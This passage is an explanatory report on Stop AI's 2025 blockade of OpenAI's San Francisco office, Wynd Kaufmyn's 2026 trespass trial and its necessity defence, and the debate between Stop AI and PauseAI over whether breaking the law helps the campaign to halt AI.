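The first two charges overlap, but prosecutors have to prove different things for each. Section 602.1(a) requires actual interference with people trying to do business, which is not easy to show at a closed office. Section 602(k) depends on what the person intended when entering the property, and a chain, a padlock and a speech about locking the company's doors are good evidence of intent.

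The District Attorney describes the offence under section 409 as refusing to disperse "at a riot", and several news reports repeat the phrase. No account of 22 February describes a riot. The section also covers unlawful assemblies, which under section 407 can include a few people sitting together on private property to block a door. Section 409 can also apply to people who took no part in the blockade, if they stay after a lawful order to leave. A group that holds a blockade in the middle of an advertised lawful rally therefore puts its more cautious supporters at some risk. The risk was probably small that day, because officers had told the protesters they could use the pavement.

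District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said after the trial that the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her statement goes further than the charges, since neither of the trespass offences requires proof that anybody was in danger. Her office mentions no injury or threat in its summary of the evidence.

Reports say only that Reichstadter and Kirchner were charged with trespassing and other offences. Their charges covered more incidents than Kaufmyn's because they were already being prosecuted over the 2024 blockades when they returned to OpenAI in February.

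### The postponed trial

Stop AI's members did not go on trial in 2025, though several reports give the impression that they did. The founders' first trial date was 6 January 2025, but Stop AI expected the court to postpone it until later that month. By the autumn, all three defendants were awaiting trial.

A hearing on 21 November 2025 only postponed the trial to 5 December, according to Levy's report for KALW, although the headline said the trial had begun. The court then moved it to 29 January 2026. The trial opened in June 2026, about seventeen months after the first date, with Kaufmyn as the only defendant.

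KQED reported in December 2025 that the three readily admitted having prevented OpenAI's business operations, so the delay did not come from a dispute over what had happened. They were going to court to publicise their cause, and Stop AI said the trial would be the first time in history that "a jury of normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction from AI. The defence had served a subpoena on Sam Altman to make him testify, and at the November hearing Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision on it to the trial judge.

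The jury in June 2026 considered only the events of 22 February 2025. The three blockades of 2024, which took place on working days and may have caused more disruption, have not reached a jury in any reported case.

### Reichstadter's detention and the warrant for Kirchner

After one of Reichstadter's arrests, a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December 2025, two days before the trial was due to start, he announced on X that he would keep protesting there. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day, and he was held in San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating the order. He was still there without bond on 5 December, when KQED reported on the case.

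It is unclear how long he was in jail or what became of the alleged violation. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, since Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes him, close to tears, speaking beside her on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF also says that Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco, so Reichstadter had not been tried there by June 2026. No later report seems to say whether prosecutors dropped his charges, settled them or still intend to try him.

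His connection with Stop AI at the time of the December arrest is also uncertain. Stop AI has said that it removed him in August 2025, but KQED called him a member in December, and Gazetteer SF counted him among the group's current activists the following June. He appears to have announced the December protest on his own account. The evidence does not establish that the protest was a blockade organised by Stop AI, or that the group had cut him off.

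Kirchner missed the hearing in his trespass case on 21 November 2025, and Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats that the authorities attributed to him, but the warrant was for missing the hearing. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him by June 2026, when Kaufmyn pleaded with him on camera at her press conference to get in touch. His case has presumably stalled because he is missing.

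### The verdict and the sentence

Stop AI had hoped the trial would put the danger of AI before the public, but when it began, only about 20 members gathered at City Hall, most dressed in red, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn said the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear, which left little time to publicise the trial. She faced up to a year in jail, guessed she would get about 30 days, and said she was "willing to accept the consequences".

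Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty and argued that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm. The jury convicted her on all four counts, and the District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. She said afterwards that the verdict surprised her, given the expert testimony in her favour, and had made her "disappointed in humans".

One of the four convictions apparently did not stand. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the charge of business interference "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and assembly. Mishaan almost certainly meant the charge under section 602.1(a), which exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. That would leave the charge of trespassing with intent to interfere and the two assembly offences.

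Mishaan's remark is the only public account of the dismissal, and she was speaking for the defence, but a lawyer is unlikely to misreport a ruling that anyone could check with the court. The District Attorney's release lists all four convictions because it came out straight after the verdict, and later articles that relied on it still include the fourth. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, for instance, says that Kaufmyn was in jail for charges including "interfering with a business". If Mishaan is right, the correct count is three convictions.

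Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. Mishaan explained that Kaufmyn would serve only seven, because each day in custody would count as two. This is why some reports give the sentence as one week and others as two. Kaufmyn also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

The sentence came with a 20-yard stay-away order, so she can no longer stand on the stretch of pavement the police offered her on 22 February, even to hold a sign.

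Kaufmyn, then 69, began her jail term on Friday 14 August 2026. She spoke to Democracy Now! by telephone from the county jail on a Wednesday, presumably 19 August. She said her reasons for the blockade included surveillance, job losses, suicides, the use of AI in Gaza and the danger of AI killing everyone. Her time in jail seems to have attracted far more press coverage than the opening of her trial.

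### Whether she was the first person jailed

Democracy Now! introduced Kaufmyn as "believed to be the first person jailed for protesting the development of artificial intelligence". IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* makes nearly the same claim, also hedged. Neither mentions Reichstadter, who had been in the same county jail eight months earlier after protesting outside the same company.

Reichstadter was held in jail before Kaufmyn, but he was awaiting trial and had only been accused of breaching a court order, whereas she was serving a sentence after a conviction. She may well be the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI development. No other case has come to light, but a worldwide first is hard to establish, and neither outlet says who checked.

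The phrase "for protesting" is also slightly imprecise in both cases. The jury convicted Kaufmyn for what she did on OpenAI's property, while Reichstadter was accused of going somewhere a judge had told him not to go.

Kaufmyn has not made much of being first. IBTimes UK reports that she played down David Krueger's comparison of her with Rosa Parks because her sentence was so short. She had been jailed for brief periods before, during decades of activism over nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine. Reichstadter had also used this kind of protest for other causes before taking it up against AI.

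### Since the sentence

No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal against Kaufmyn's conviction or the result of Mishaan's planned challenge to the stay-away order. As Stop AI turned its attention to City Hall, Kaufmyn hoped to win over the city's supervisors, particularly the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, who had once come to her divorce party.

Other people have since used similar tactics against OpenAI. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied the company's office in Washington, D.C., in a protest that was not a Stop AI action. According to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), the occupation lasted about two hours and ended in their arrest. There were more than four times as many arrests as when the door was chained in San Francisco.

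## The necessity defence

Kaufmyn did not deny sitting in front of OpenAI's chained door. She argued necessity, a defence that excuses people who commit an offence to prevent a greater, imminent harm when they have no adequate lawful alternative. The textbook example is a prisoner who escapes from a burning jail. Protesters against nuclear weapons, abortion, wars and fossil fuels have often tried the defence, usually without success.

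### What a defendant must prove

California judges explain necessity to jurors with a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). It requires a defendant to prove six things:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or somebody else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. What she did was not more dangerous than what she was trying to avoid.
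4. She really believed that her act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in her position would have believed it too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Prosecutors must still prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant must prove necessity by showing that each of the six requirements is more likely than not to have been met. The Judicial Council cites the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Waters* (1985) for this rule. The defendant in that case had escaped from a county jail and complained on appeal that the judge had put the burden of proving necessity on him.

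The Judicial Council describes necessity as a policy decision not to punish someone even though the prosecution has proved the crime. The defence does not contradict any part of the charge, so the Stop AI defendants could admit what they had done and still plead not guilty.

The judge must instruct the jury on necessity if the defendant asks and there is substantial evidence for the defence, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find in the defendant's favour. If the evidence for any element is insufficient, the judge can refuse. Lexplug's case summary *People v. Miceli* describes a man who lost his appeal over such a refusal because he had a legal alternative and had not shown that complaining to the police would have been futile.

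### The emergency

Human extinction is plainly a significant harm, so the difficulty is showing that the threat is already an emergency. Before the trial, Kaufmyn told KQED that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Her lawyer could argue that an emergency begins when people are about to lose their chance to prevent a disaster, which may be long before anyone dies. Reichstadter made a similar point when he accused AI companies of pushing humanity towards a cliff without knowing how close the edge was. The disaster need not be certain either. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could cause human extinction, and most people would treat a one-in-five chance of dying as an emergency.

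The prosecution had a straightforward answer in California case law. The state's Supreme Court requires evidence of "an emergency situation involving the imminence of greater harm", in a passage from *People v. Trujeque* (2015) that the legal research service Alexi reproduces. One to three years is a long time by that standard, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI was about to do anything unusual on 22 February 2025. Jurors should judge the emergency as it looked on the day, but they almost certainly noticed that the feared harm had not happened in the more than fifteen months before they sat.

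Kaufmyn believes AI is already causing harms such as suicides and deaths in Gaza. Citing these harms would make the emergency easier to prove, but it would also make the blockade harder to justify, because locking one office door for an afternoon would do very little about them.

### Lawful alternatives

An alternative has to be adequate, and the defence could argue that the alternatives to blockades were not. Scientists had been signing open letters for two years, the companies had ignored the call for a six-month pause, and no government had stopped them. KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Protest Trial Opens in San Francisco* reports a similar argument, made to a jury in May 2026, a few weeks before Kaufmyn's trial. Defence lawyer Shaffy Moeel told jurors that her client had posted on social media, called Congress, written letters and joined protests over Gaza before she helped block the bridge,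 "but nothing changes". No published report describes what Kaufmyn had tried before she turned to blockades.

The prosecution could argue that the protesters had a lawful alternative, since the police had offered them the pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. A defence lawyer might reply that people on the pavement cannot stop anyone from building AGI, but the people in front of the door weren't stopping anyone either, because the office was closed. The chain mainly brought them attention, which they could have sought lawfully.

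PauseAI's example also made the defence harder to argue. Its members shared Kaufmyn's fear but were lobbying and demonstrating legally. The defence would have had to show that this work was futile, not just that it had yet to succeed. If failing to persuade a legislature were enough, the losing side in almost any political dispute could claim necessity. The lack of a legal alternative was probably the hardest element for Kaufmyn to prove.

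### Danger, belief and responsibility

Kaufmyn had a much stronger case on the third element. The prosecution could raise the risk of trapping someone in a fire, but the office was closed. A juror who accepted that the blockade was helping to avert extinction would have given that risk little weight.

Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail was good evidence that she sincerely feared the danger. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" in his speech just before he fastened the chain, which is evidence that the protesters were thinking in these terms at the time. Stop AI later described its actions as attempts to slow OpenAI down.

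However, the fourth element concerns what a defendant believed about the act. Kaufmyn had to believe that blocking the door was necessary to prevent the harm, and the prosecution could cite the choice of a Saturday, among other things, as evidence that the protesters wanted publicity. People can want publicity because they think it will prevent a catastrophe, but blocking the door is then a much less direct way of preventing it.

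The same problem affects the fifth element, reasonable belief. The defence had strong material on the danger itself. Sam Altman, the head of the company, had said that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", which Kaufmyn quoted outside the court, according to Gazetteer SF. Altman had also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so it is difficult to call that fear unreasonable. But he and the other signatories had not concluded that chaining a door was necessary. The defence had to persuade jurors that a reasonable person would believe it was, as well as believing that the danger was real.

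The sixth element, that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency, was no problem for Kaufmyn, who taught computing at a city college and was not building AI.

### Why courts usually refuse protesters

The best-known American ruling against protesters is *United States v. Schoon* (1991), from the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. About thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood. The court held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience.

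They gave three main reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted does not count as a harm that a court can weigh against the offence. The protest is unlikely to prevent the harm by itself, because someone else, usually Congress, would have to act. Protesters always have a legal alternative, since they can ask Congress to change its mind.

Stop AI's blockade was indirect disobedience, so *Schoon* would have barred the necessity defence in a federal court, although some of the ruling's reasoning fits the blockade less well. Congress never adopted a policy of building AGI at OpenAI, so the point about respecting lawful government policy has less force against people protesting at a private company. A blockade can also interfere directly with a company's work, whereas a protest in a Tucson tax office could not stop money going to El Salvador. This difference would have helped Stop AI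 more if it had blocked a working office or a data centre that day. The point that protesters could ask Congress to act applies fully to Stop AI.

Even without *Schoon*, federal judges screen the defence strictly. Defendants cannot put it to a jury unless their evidence, read as favourably as possible, establishes every element. The commentary in the Ninth Circuit's federal jury instruction *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* traces the defence to situations in which physical forces beyond people's control made breaking the law the lesser evil.

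Some protesters have done better in state courts. In *People v. Jarka* (1985), an Illinois judge let people who had demonstrated at a naval training centre argue necessity over nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, and the jury acquitted them. In 2016 the climate activist Ken Ward closed a valve on a pipeline that carried Canadian oil into Washington State. His trial judge did not let him argue necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals overturned the conviction because he had been entitled to present the defence to the jury, but it did not rule that he had been right to close the valve. Ward had also physically stopped the oil for a while, so he had a stronger argument than Kaufmyn that his act could prevent harm.

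### Which rulings bind a California court

*Schoon* did not bind Michael Begert, the judge in Kaufmyn's trial, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting federal criminal law, and California courts decide for themselves what California's defences mean. *Ward* did not bind him either, though he could have found the reasoning in both cases persuasive. The acquittal in *Jarka* binds nobody, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent. For the same reason, an acquittal in Kaufmyn's trial would not have given Stop AI permission to go on blocking doors.

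Decisions of the California Supreme Court do bind the state's trial judges, so the imminence requirement in *Trujeque* applied. Published decisions of the state's Court of Appeal also bind them, including *People v. Garziano* (1991), which deals directly with protest. The Judicial Council summarises it as denying the defence to anyone, such as a demonstrator at an abortion clinic, who tries to interfere with another person's exercise of a constitutional right. Prosecutors might have tried to extend this to OpenAI's staff, but working at a private company is not obviously a constitutional right of the same kind.

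The Judicial Council mentions no general rule against protesters like the one in *Schoon*, so a San Francisco judge could consider Kaufmyn's evidence element by element. The Golden Gate Bridge defendants were arguing necessity in the same city at almost the same time. Their lawyers could show an emergency more easily than Kaufmyn's could, because people were already dying in Gaza, but blocking commuters in California was a very indirect way of saving them. The prosecutor, Angela Roze, told jurors that they might agree with the cause but that it did not justify breaking the law. The jury convicted the defendants of false imprisonment.

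### The subpoena served on Sam Altman

The Stop AI defence wanted Altman as a witness. In early November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, climbed onto the stage of a San Francisco theatre where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The investigator held out an envelope and announced a subpoena, a formal order to give evidence. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, the office said its investigators had already tried several times to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal.

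Quartz also reported that Altman would now have to testify, which turned out to be wrong. His lawyers asked the court to quash (cancel) the subpoena, and Gazetteer SF reports that the court did so in December. Nobody has published the reasons. When her trial opened, Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue the subpoena, and said that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed the necessity defence. There is no report that he testified.

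The defence may not have lost much. Reichstadter wanted Altman to admit that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity", which Altman was unlikely to do. The defence could probably have used his earlier public warnings to explain why Kaufmyn was afraid. His testimony might have been more useful on what OpenAI was doing in February 2025, because that was relevant to whether there was an emergency and outsiders could not easily establish it.

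### Stuart Russell's testimony

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, testified for Kaufmyn as an expert witness. News outlets did not report what he told the jury. NDTV quotes him as saying, "Wynd stood up for her beliefs and is being punished," but he must have said this after the trial, because she had not yet been punished when he testified.

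Russell's evidence is easy to confuse with his testimony in a different case involving OpenAI. Elon Musk was suing the company in federal court in Oakland, claiming that it had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit, and Russell was his paid expert. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* describes an exchange about extinction in Russell's pre-trial testimony from December 2025. OpenAI tried to exclude him, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", but The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that Altman had signed the same extinction statement as Russell.

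At the Oakland trial in May 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not let Russell discuss extinction with the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he talked instead about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and the dangers of a race between companies. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. Those risks were central to the defence in Kaufmyn's trial, so Russell presumably had more freedom to discuss them there.

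Russell could help show that there was an emergency and that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. He was less obviously qualified to say whether lobbying would fail or whether using a chain would help, and those were the weaker parts of her case.

### Whether the jury considered necessity

When her trial opened, Kaufmyn did not know whether Begert would let the jury consider the defence. She told Gazetteer SF that the trial would probably take ten days if he did and less if he did not. No published report describes his ruling or his instructions to the jury.

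The judge probably allowed the necessity defence. David Krueger, who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference on the day the trial opened, told reporters afterwards that "the jury rejected" it. *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, likewise says that jurors were not convinced the argument justified the blockade. Kaufmyn was surprised that they convicted her after hearing Russell. A judge would have had little reason to let an AI researcher testify at a trespass trial unless necessity was at least potentially an issue.

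A judge can let a jury hear evidence of necessity and still not let it acquit on that basis. In 2016 a judge in Washington State allowed five activists who had blocked an oil train to call experts on climate change, but then refused to instruct the jury on necessity. Something similar could have happened in San Francisco, and people outside the courtroom might still have said that the jury rejected the defence. The District Attorney did not mention necessity when announcing the verdict. Kaufmyn's trial also seems to have been shorter than the ten days she had guessed it would take.

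Many protesters do not get a jury instruction on necessity. If Begert did give one for Kaufmyn, it would mean that he thought a reasonable jury could find for her on all six elements, or at least that he preferred not to risk a successful appeal by refusing. The trial transcript would show whether he gave it.

### What the verdict decided

If the jurors considered necessity, they decided that Kaufmyn had failed to prove at least one of its six elements. The guilty verdict does not show which one, and different jurors may have had different doubts. They could have accepted everything Russell told them about AI and still convicted her because she could have moved to the pavement. They could also have thought that extinction was too remote to be an emergency. Because the burden of proof was on her, they could reject the defence without finding that any of her claims were false.

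The verdict is therefore not a finding on whether AI threatens human extinction, the question Stop AI had hoped to put to a jury, and an acquittal would not have been one either. ynet describes the question as whether fear of AI permits people to break the law, not whether AI is dangerous. This is more accurate, but the two questions overlap, because jurors cannot assess an emergency without considering the danger.

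Necessity also played no part in the later dismissal of the business-interference charge, which Kaufmyn's lawyer explained to Gazetteer SF on other grounds. If Begert never gave the necessity instruction, the verdict decided even less, because the jurors could not lawfully have acquitted Kaufmyn on that ground, whatever they thought about AI.

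## The case for and against breaking the law

Kaufmyn's jury decided whether she had committed a crime, but it did not have to decide whether blocking OpenAI's door was morally wrong or whether it helped the halt movement. The moral and tactical questions are also separate, since a blockade could be permissible and still be a waste of effort, and a campaigner can refuse to break the law for tactical reasons without thinking badly of people who do. Stop AI and PauseAI argue mostly about what works, though both sometimes present the dispute as a matter of principle.

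### Stop AI's argument

Stop AI has never set out its case formally, but its *Proposal*, press releases and website contain roughly this argument:

1. AGI is likely to cause human extinction, and it could arrive very soon.
2. Lawful campaigning is too slow to prevent this.
3. Blockades can slow the companies down, or rouse enough of the public to force a ban.
4. People who are willing to go to jail show that they are sincere.
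5. So blockades are justified.

Stop AI's texts vary on how likely extinction is. In July 2025 Stop AI cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers for a 19% chance that building AGI would cause extinction. That figure is alarming, but most people wouldn't call it "likely", and it has no time frame. The *Proposal* makes a much more certain claim, that continued development in China "is going to cause our extinction".

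The *Proposal* bases its timeline on predictions by people in the industry. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human the following year. In November 2024, when an interviewer asked Sam Altman what excited him about 2025, he mentioned AGI. That year ended without general agreement that anybody had built it. The *Proposal* answers the problem of missed dates by arguing that if AGI turns out to be five years away, people who acted early will have lost little, but if it is one year away and nobody acts, they will not get another chance.

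This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but it does not favour blockades, and it assumes that acting early has few drawbacks. If a group uses up its volunteers and credibility on a deadline that passes, it will have less of both when the danger comes. Some people close to Stop AI have also worried about the deadlines. Morgan reports that after Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

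### Whether lawful campaigning is too slow

PauseAI accepts that the danger may be close, so it cannot simply tell Stop AI to be patient. It aims to reach critical mass in two to three years, according to its fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Kaufmyn and her co-defendants thought extinction might come in one to three years. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee and the law against the slave trade. Ending slavery itself took three more decades.

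PauseAI replies that politicians can act quickly once they hear from voters. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay by a PauseAI volunteer, suggests that five to ten personal letters could change a legislator's position on a new issue. That figure is based on interviews, and a treaty would require much more than changing one legislator's position.

Still, Stop AI needs to show that blockades attract people faster than lawful campaigning does, and its own history is discouraging. Two years after its founding, it gathered about 20 people at City Hall. PauseAI had groups in more than fifteen countries by mid-2026 and says that about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. The comparison is not entirely fair, because PauseAI started earlier and recruits in far more places. But if lawbreaking attracted people much faster, there should be some sign of it in San Francisco by now.

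### How many people a month of barricades would need

A rough calculation can test Stop AI's 2024 claim that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI development by barricading offices and data centres.

Suppose that Stop AI tried to keep everyone out of OpenAI's San Francisco offices for a month, and left every other company alone. Its event pages and press releases have named three addresses. The other assumptions are illustrative, and some are guesses:

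- Each building has two usable entrances, which makes six.
- The offices open for ten hours a day, on 20 working days.
- A blockade lasts two hours before the police clear it, about as long as the students' occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026.
- Each blockade takes three people, and the police arrest them all. Transformer reports three arrests at the chained door in February 2025.
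- After one arrest, a court orders the person to stay away, and the person obeys.

The number of people needed is then:

doors × (hours open ÷ hours held) × people per blockade × days ÷ arrests per person

Keeping one door shut all day takes five blockades in a row, so keeping six doors shut takes 30 blockades and 90 arrests a day. Over 20 days, that is 1,800 arrests, each of a different person, because nobody can return.

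| Scenario | Arrests per day | People needed for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions as above | 90 | 1,800 |
| Police take five hours to clear each door | 36 | 720 |
| Volunteers keep returning until their fourth arrest | 90 | 450 |
| Slow police and returning volunteers | 36 | 180 |
| One door, one two-hour blockade a day, one arrest each | 3 | 60 |

Reichstadter was arrested about four times over more than five months, and he later went to jail for allegedly breaching a stay-away order.

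Stop AI had about 35 people at its rally in February 2025 and expected six to risk arrest. If all 20 people at City Hall in 2026 had volunteered, they could have covered the six doors for two hours on the first morning, with two people to spare. If the police had been slow and each person had been arrested four times, they would have lasted a little over two days. Blocking a single door, as in the last row, is more realistic for a group like this, but OpenAI's staff could use another entrance.

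Even 1,800 people would probably not have stopped OpenAI's work. Many engineers could work from home, and a training run in a distant data centre does not depend on anyone getting into a San Francisco office. Blocking four other companies on the same scale would take another 7,200 people, or 9,000 in all, not counting those needed to block data centres. A small group could not make Stop AI's claim true, though a mass movement might.

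### Rousing the public

Elsewhere in the *Proposal*, Stop AI relies more on public opinion than on the barricades. It wants 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, to join active, peaceful protest, and believes this would be enough to stop AI development. It takes the threshold from Erica Chenoweth's research. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington about AI, and joining a march is a much smaller commitment than getting arrested.

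The threshold also comes from research that Stop AI itself describes as being about overthrowing tyrannical governments, whereas Stop AI wants an existing government to pass a law. A campaign that brings millions of people onto the streets usually has many more sympathisers who stay at home, so the crowds may be partly a result of political success.

Stop AI's other precedent is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. A new Labour government adopted that policy in 2024, and Stop AI credits the roadblocks. But Labour had promised the policy in its election manifesto, and it is hard to say how much the roadblocks contributed.

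Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, has a more developed theory of disruption, which *Explaining the Joke* summarises fairly, although its author disagrees with much of it. Hallam does not mind if most people dislike a protest, as long as they still approve of the cause. He wants the few who like it, because they are ready to do difficult things. The authorities must then either ignore the protesters, whose numbers can keep growing, or overreact, which brings the protesters sympathy. Reichstadter seems to have had something similar in mind when he told Morgan that his work was "not necessarily about reaching everybody".

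This theory fits a tiny group better than the 3.5% plan does, but it also predicts growth, and Stop AI has not grown much. San Francisco's authorities arrested a few people, took more than a year to try one of them, and gave her a short sentence, which is neither of the responses Hallam expects. In some experiments, extreme tactics also reduced onlookers' support for a movement.

PauseAI's fundraising post cites older research that suggests another difficulty. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign, with people who applied but withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but the participants had more experience of organising and more ties to others who were going. If blockades work the same way, a stranger who is impressed by one on the news is still unlikely to join the next.

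### Jail as proof of sincerity

Stop AI often implies, without quite stating, that going to jail proves sincerity. In 2025 it promised to protest against OpenAI "until our death". There is little reason to doubt that its members are sincere.

PauseAI also values commitment. In its fundraising post, it borrows social movement scholar Charles Tilly's idea that political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A week in jail shows far more commitment than an email from PauseAI's lobbying tool, which takes less than a minute to send. But jail may make a protester look less worthy to people who disapprove of lawbreaking, and it doesn't add to the movement's numbers. It is also evidence only about the protester, so a legislator could be certain that Kaufmyn is frightened and still think she is mistaken.

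### What the stakes would permit

The blockade of 22 February 2025 needed very little moral justification, because protesters sat in front of an empty office on a Saturday. Many people who think the risk of extinction is negligible would still forgive a sincere protester for that.

A month of blockades would be much harder to justify, because it would keep many people from their work and make the fire risk more serious. Once a protest does real harm to other people, its morality depends on whether it is likely to work. Someone might argue from expected value that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweighs these harms. But that calculation must also include the chance that a blockade makes a ban less likely, and any lawful tactic with slightly better prospects would have a higher expected value.

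In a notice for the November 2025 court hearing, which Techdirt quotes, Kirchner claimed a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from developing superintelligence, and compared letting it continue to allowing the murder of people he loved. If that comparison is right, it is hard to see why the obligation would end at trespass, since most people think they may use some force to prevent a murder.

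Stop AI's *Proposal* argues against violence on the grounds that it would not work. That reason might not restrain someone who came to think it would. By the end of 2025 the group also had a better reason, one that did not depend on predicting what would work. Morgan describes a vigil at which members prayed for the people who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred.

### PauseAI's argument

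PauseAI's reasons for staying within the law come from several documents and interviews, and they fit together like this:

1. Most of the public already favours limits on AI.
2. A pause has to come from governments, so campaigners need broad trust from people of all parties.
3. Lawbreaking costs them that trust and draws attention to the protesters instead of AI.
4. A group that allows some lawbreaking finds it harder to hold the line against violence.
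5. So PauseAI should obey the law.

The conclusion applies to PauseAI and leaves open whether others may break the law. *Explaining the Joke* calls PauseAI's lawfulness a trade-off. PauseAI wants to be open to everyone, and some people reasonably will not join a movement that encourages lawbreaking.

The fundraising post takes a similar view of the movement as a whole. It draws on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need four roles: the citizen, the change agent, the reformer and the rebel. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent, which organises ordinary people and uses protests to show how many supporters it has and how serious they are. It lists "radical activists" among the groups that "need each other to be effective", but says it will not ally with anyone whose tactics undermine its aims. It may therefore think the movement needs rebels without wanting to work with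 them.

PauseAI says in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* that it avoids personal attacks and antagonism because they are unethical, regardless of their effect on its goals. It does not seem to have made as clear a moral claim about trespass.

### Public support and political trust

Both groups claim public support. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause on AGI was "broadly popular" and that his job was to turn that popularity into action. Stop AI says that it "exercises the will of the people" and cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence.

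Stop AI and PauseAI draw opposite conclusions from polls in which most people want regulators to prevent superintelligence. Stop AI thinks a government that ignores a majority has failed its people, so the people must resist it. PauseAI thinks most politicians have not yet felt any pressure. It reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. PauseAI's explanation is more convincing, because answering a poll takes little effort and politicians know that. The polls also do not show that the public approves of blockades, since someone can support regulation and still object to protesters blocking a door.

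Neither group thinks protesters can impose a lasting halt by themselves. Elmore told The Inside View that she would not endorse any means of stopping AI progress other than democratic government. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay on LessWrong, calls for a law against further escalation of AGI capabilities. Stop AI also addresses its demands to governments, so the two groups disagree about how to get governments to act.

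PauseAI US especially worries about losing the support of one of the two major American parties. De Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, says that climate change became a partisan issue and that AI must avoid becoming one "at all costs". Elmore's volunteers include older people and Republicans, some of whom might leave if the group began chaining doors.

But conservatives break the law in protest too, and have blockaded abortion clinics for decades. Stop AI's members may put off more Republicans with their political statements than with their lawbreaking. Kaufmyn, on her way to a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policy, told Morgan that for her the cause was about being "anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". PauseAI could also lose Republicans' trust by making similar statements, even if it never broke the law.

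Coverage of Kaufmyn's case gives some support to the worry about attention, since it dwelt on whether she was the first person jailed for protesting against AI and whether she resembled Rosa Parks. But the same reports also gave her reasons, which many readers might not otherwise have heard. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* claims that even small lawful protests get good media coverage because the subject is relatively new, but that advantage probably won't last.

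Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company by "coming every day, by actually being annoying". He then fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week, which was persistent and, as far as anyone has reported, legal. Elmore had wondered in early 2024 whether even one person standing outside OpenAI for long enough could discourage people from taking jobs there. Gazetteer SF cited the hunger strike at Anthropic as one source of Stop AI's scattered publicity. Campaigners who want to be hard to ignore therefore have options between holding a two-hour rally and breaking the law.

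### Whether lawbreaking leads to violence

PauseAI mostly implies, rather than argues, that one kind of lawbreaking leads to another. The fundraising post has a table of ways the movement could fail, and its entry on "violence association" groups "violent or illegal factions" together, which seems to treat sit-ins and firebombs as the same problem.

The obvious evidence is Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI with an explicit policy of nonviolence. By November 2025, he had allegedly struck the group's new leader, Matthew Hall, and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". *You can't trust violence*, a post on LessWrong, describes the threats that followed as the first credible threat of political violence motivated by AI safety. It also describes them as surprising, because Stop AI's members liked to cite research in favour of nonviolence.

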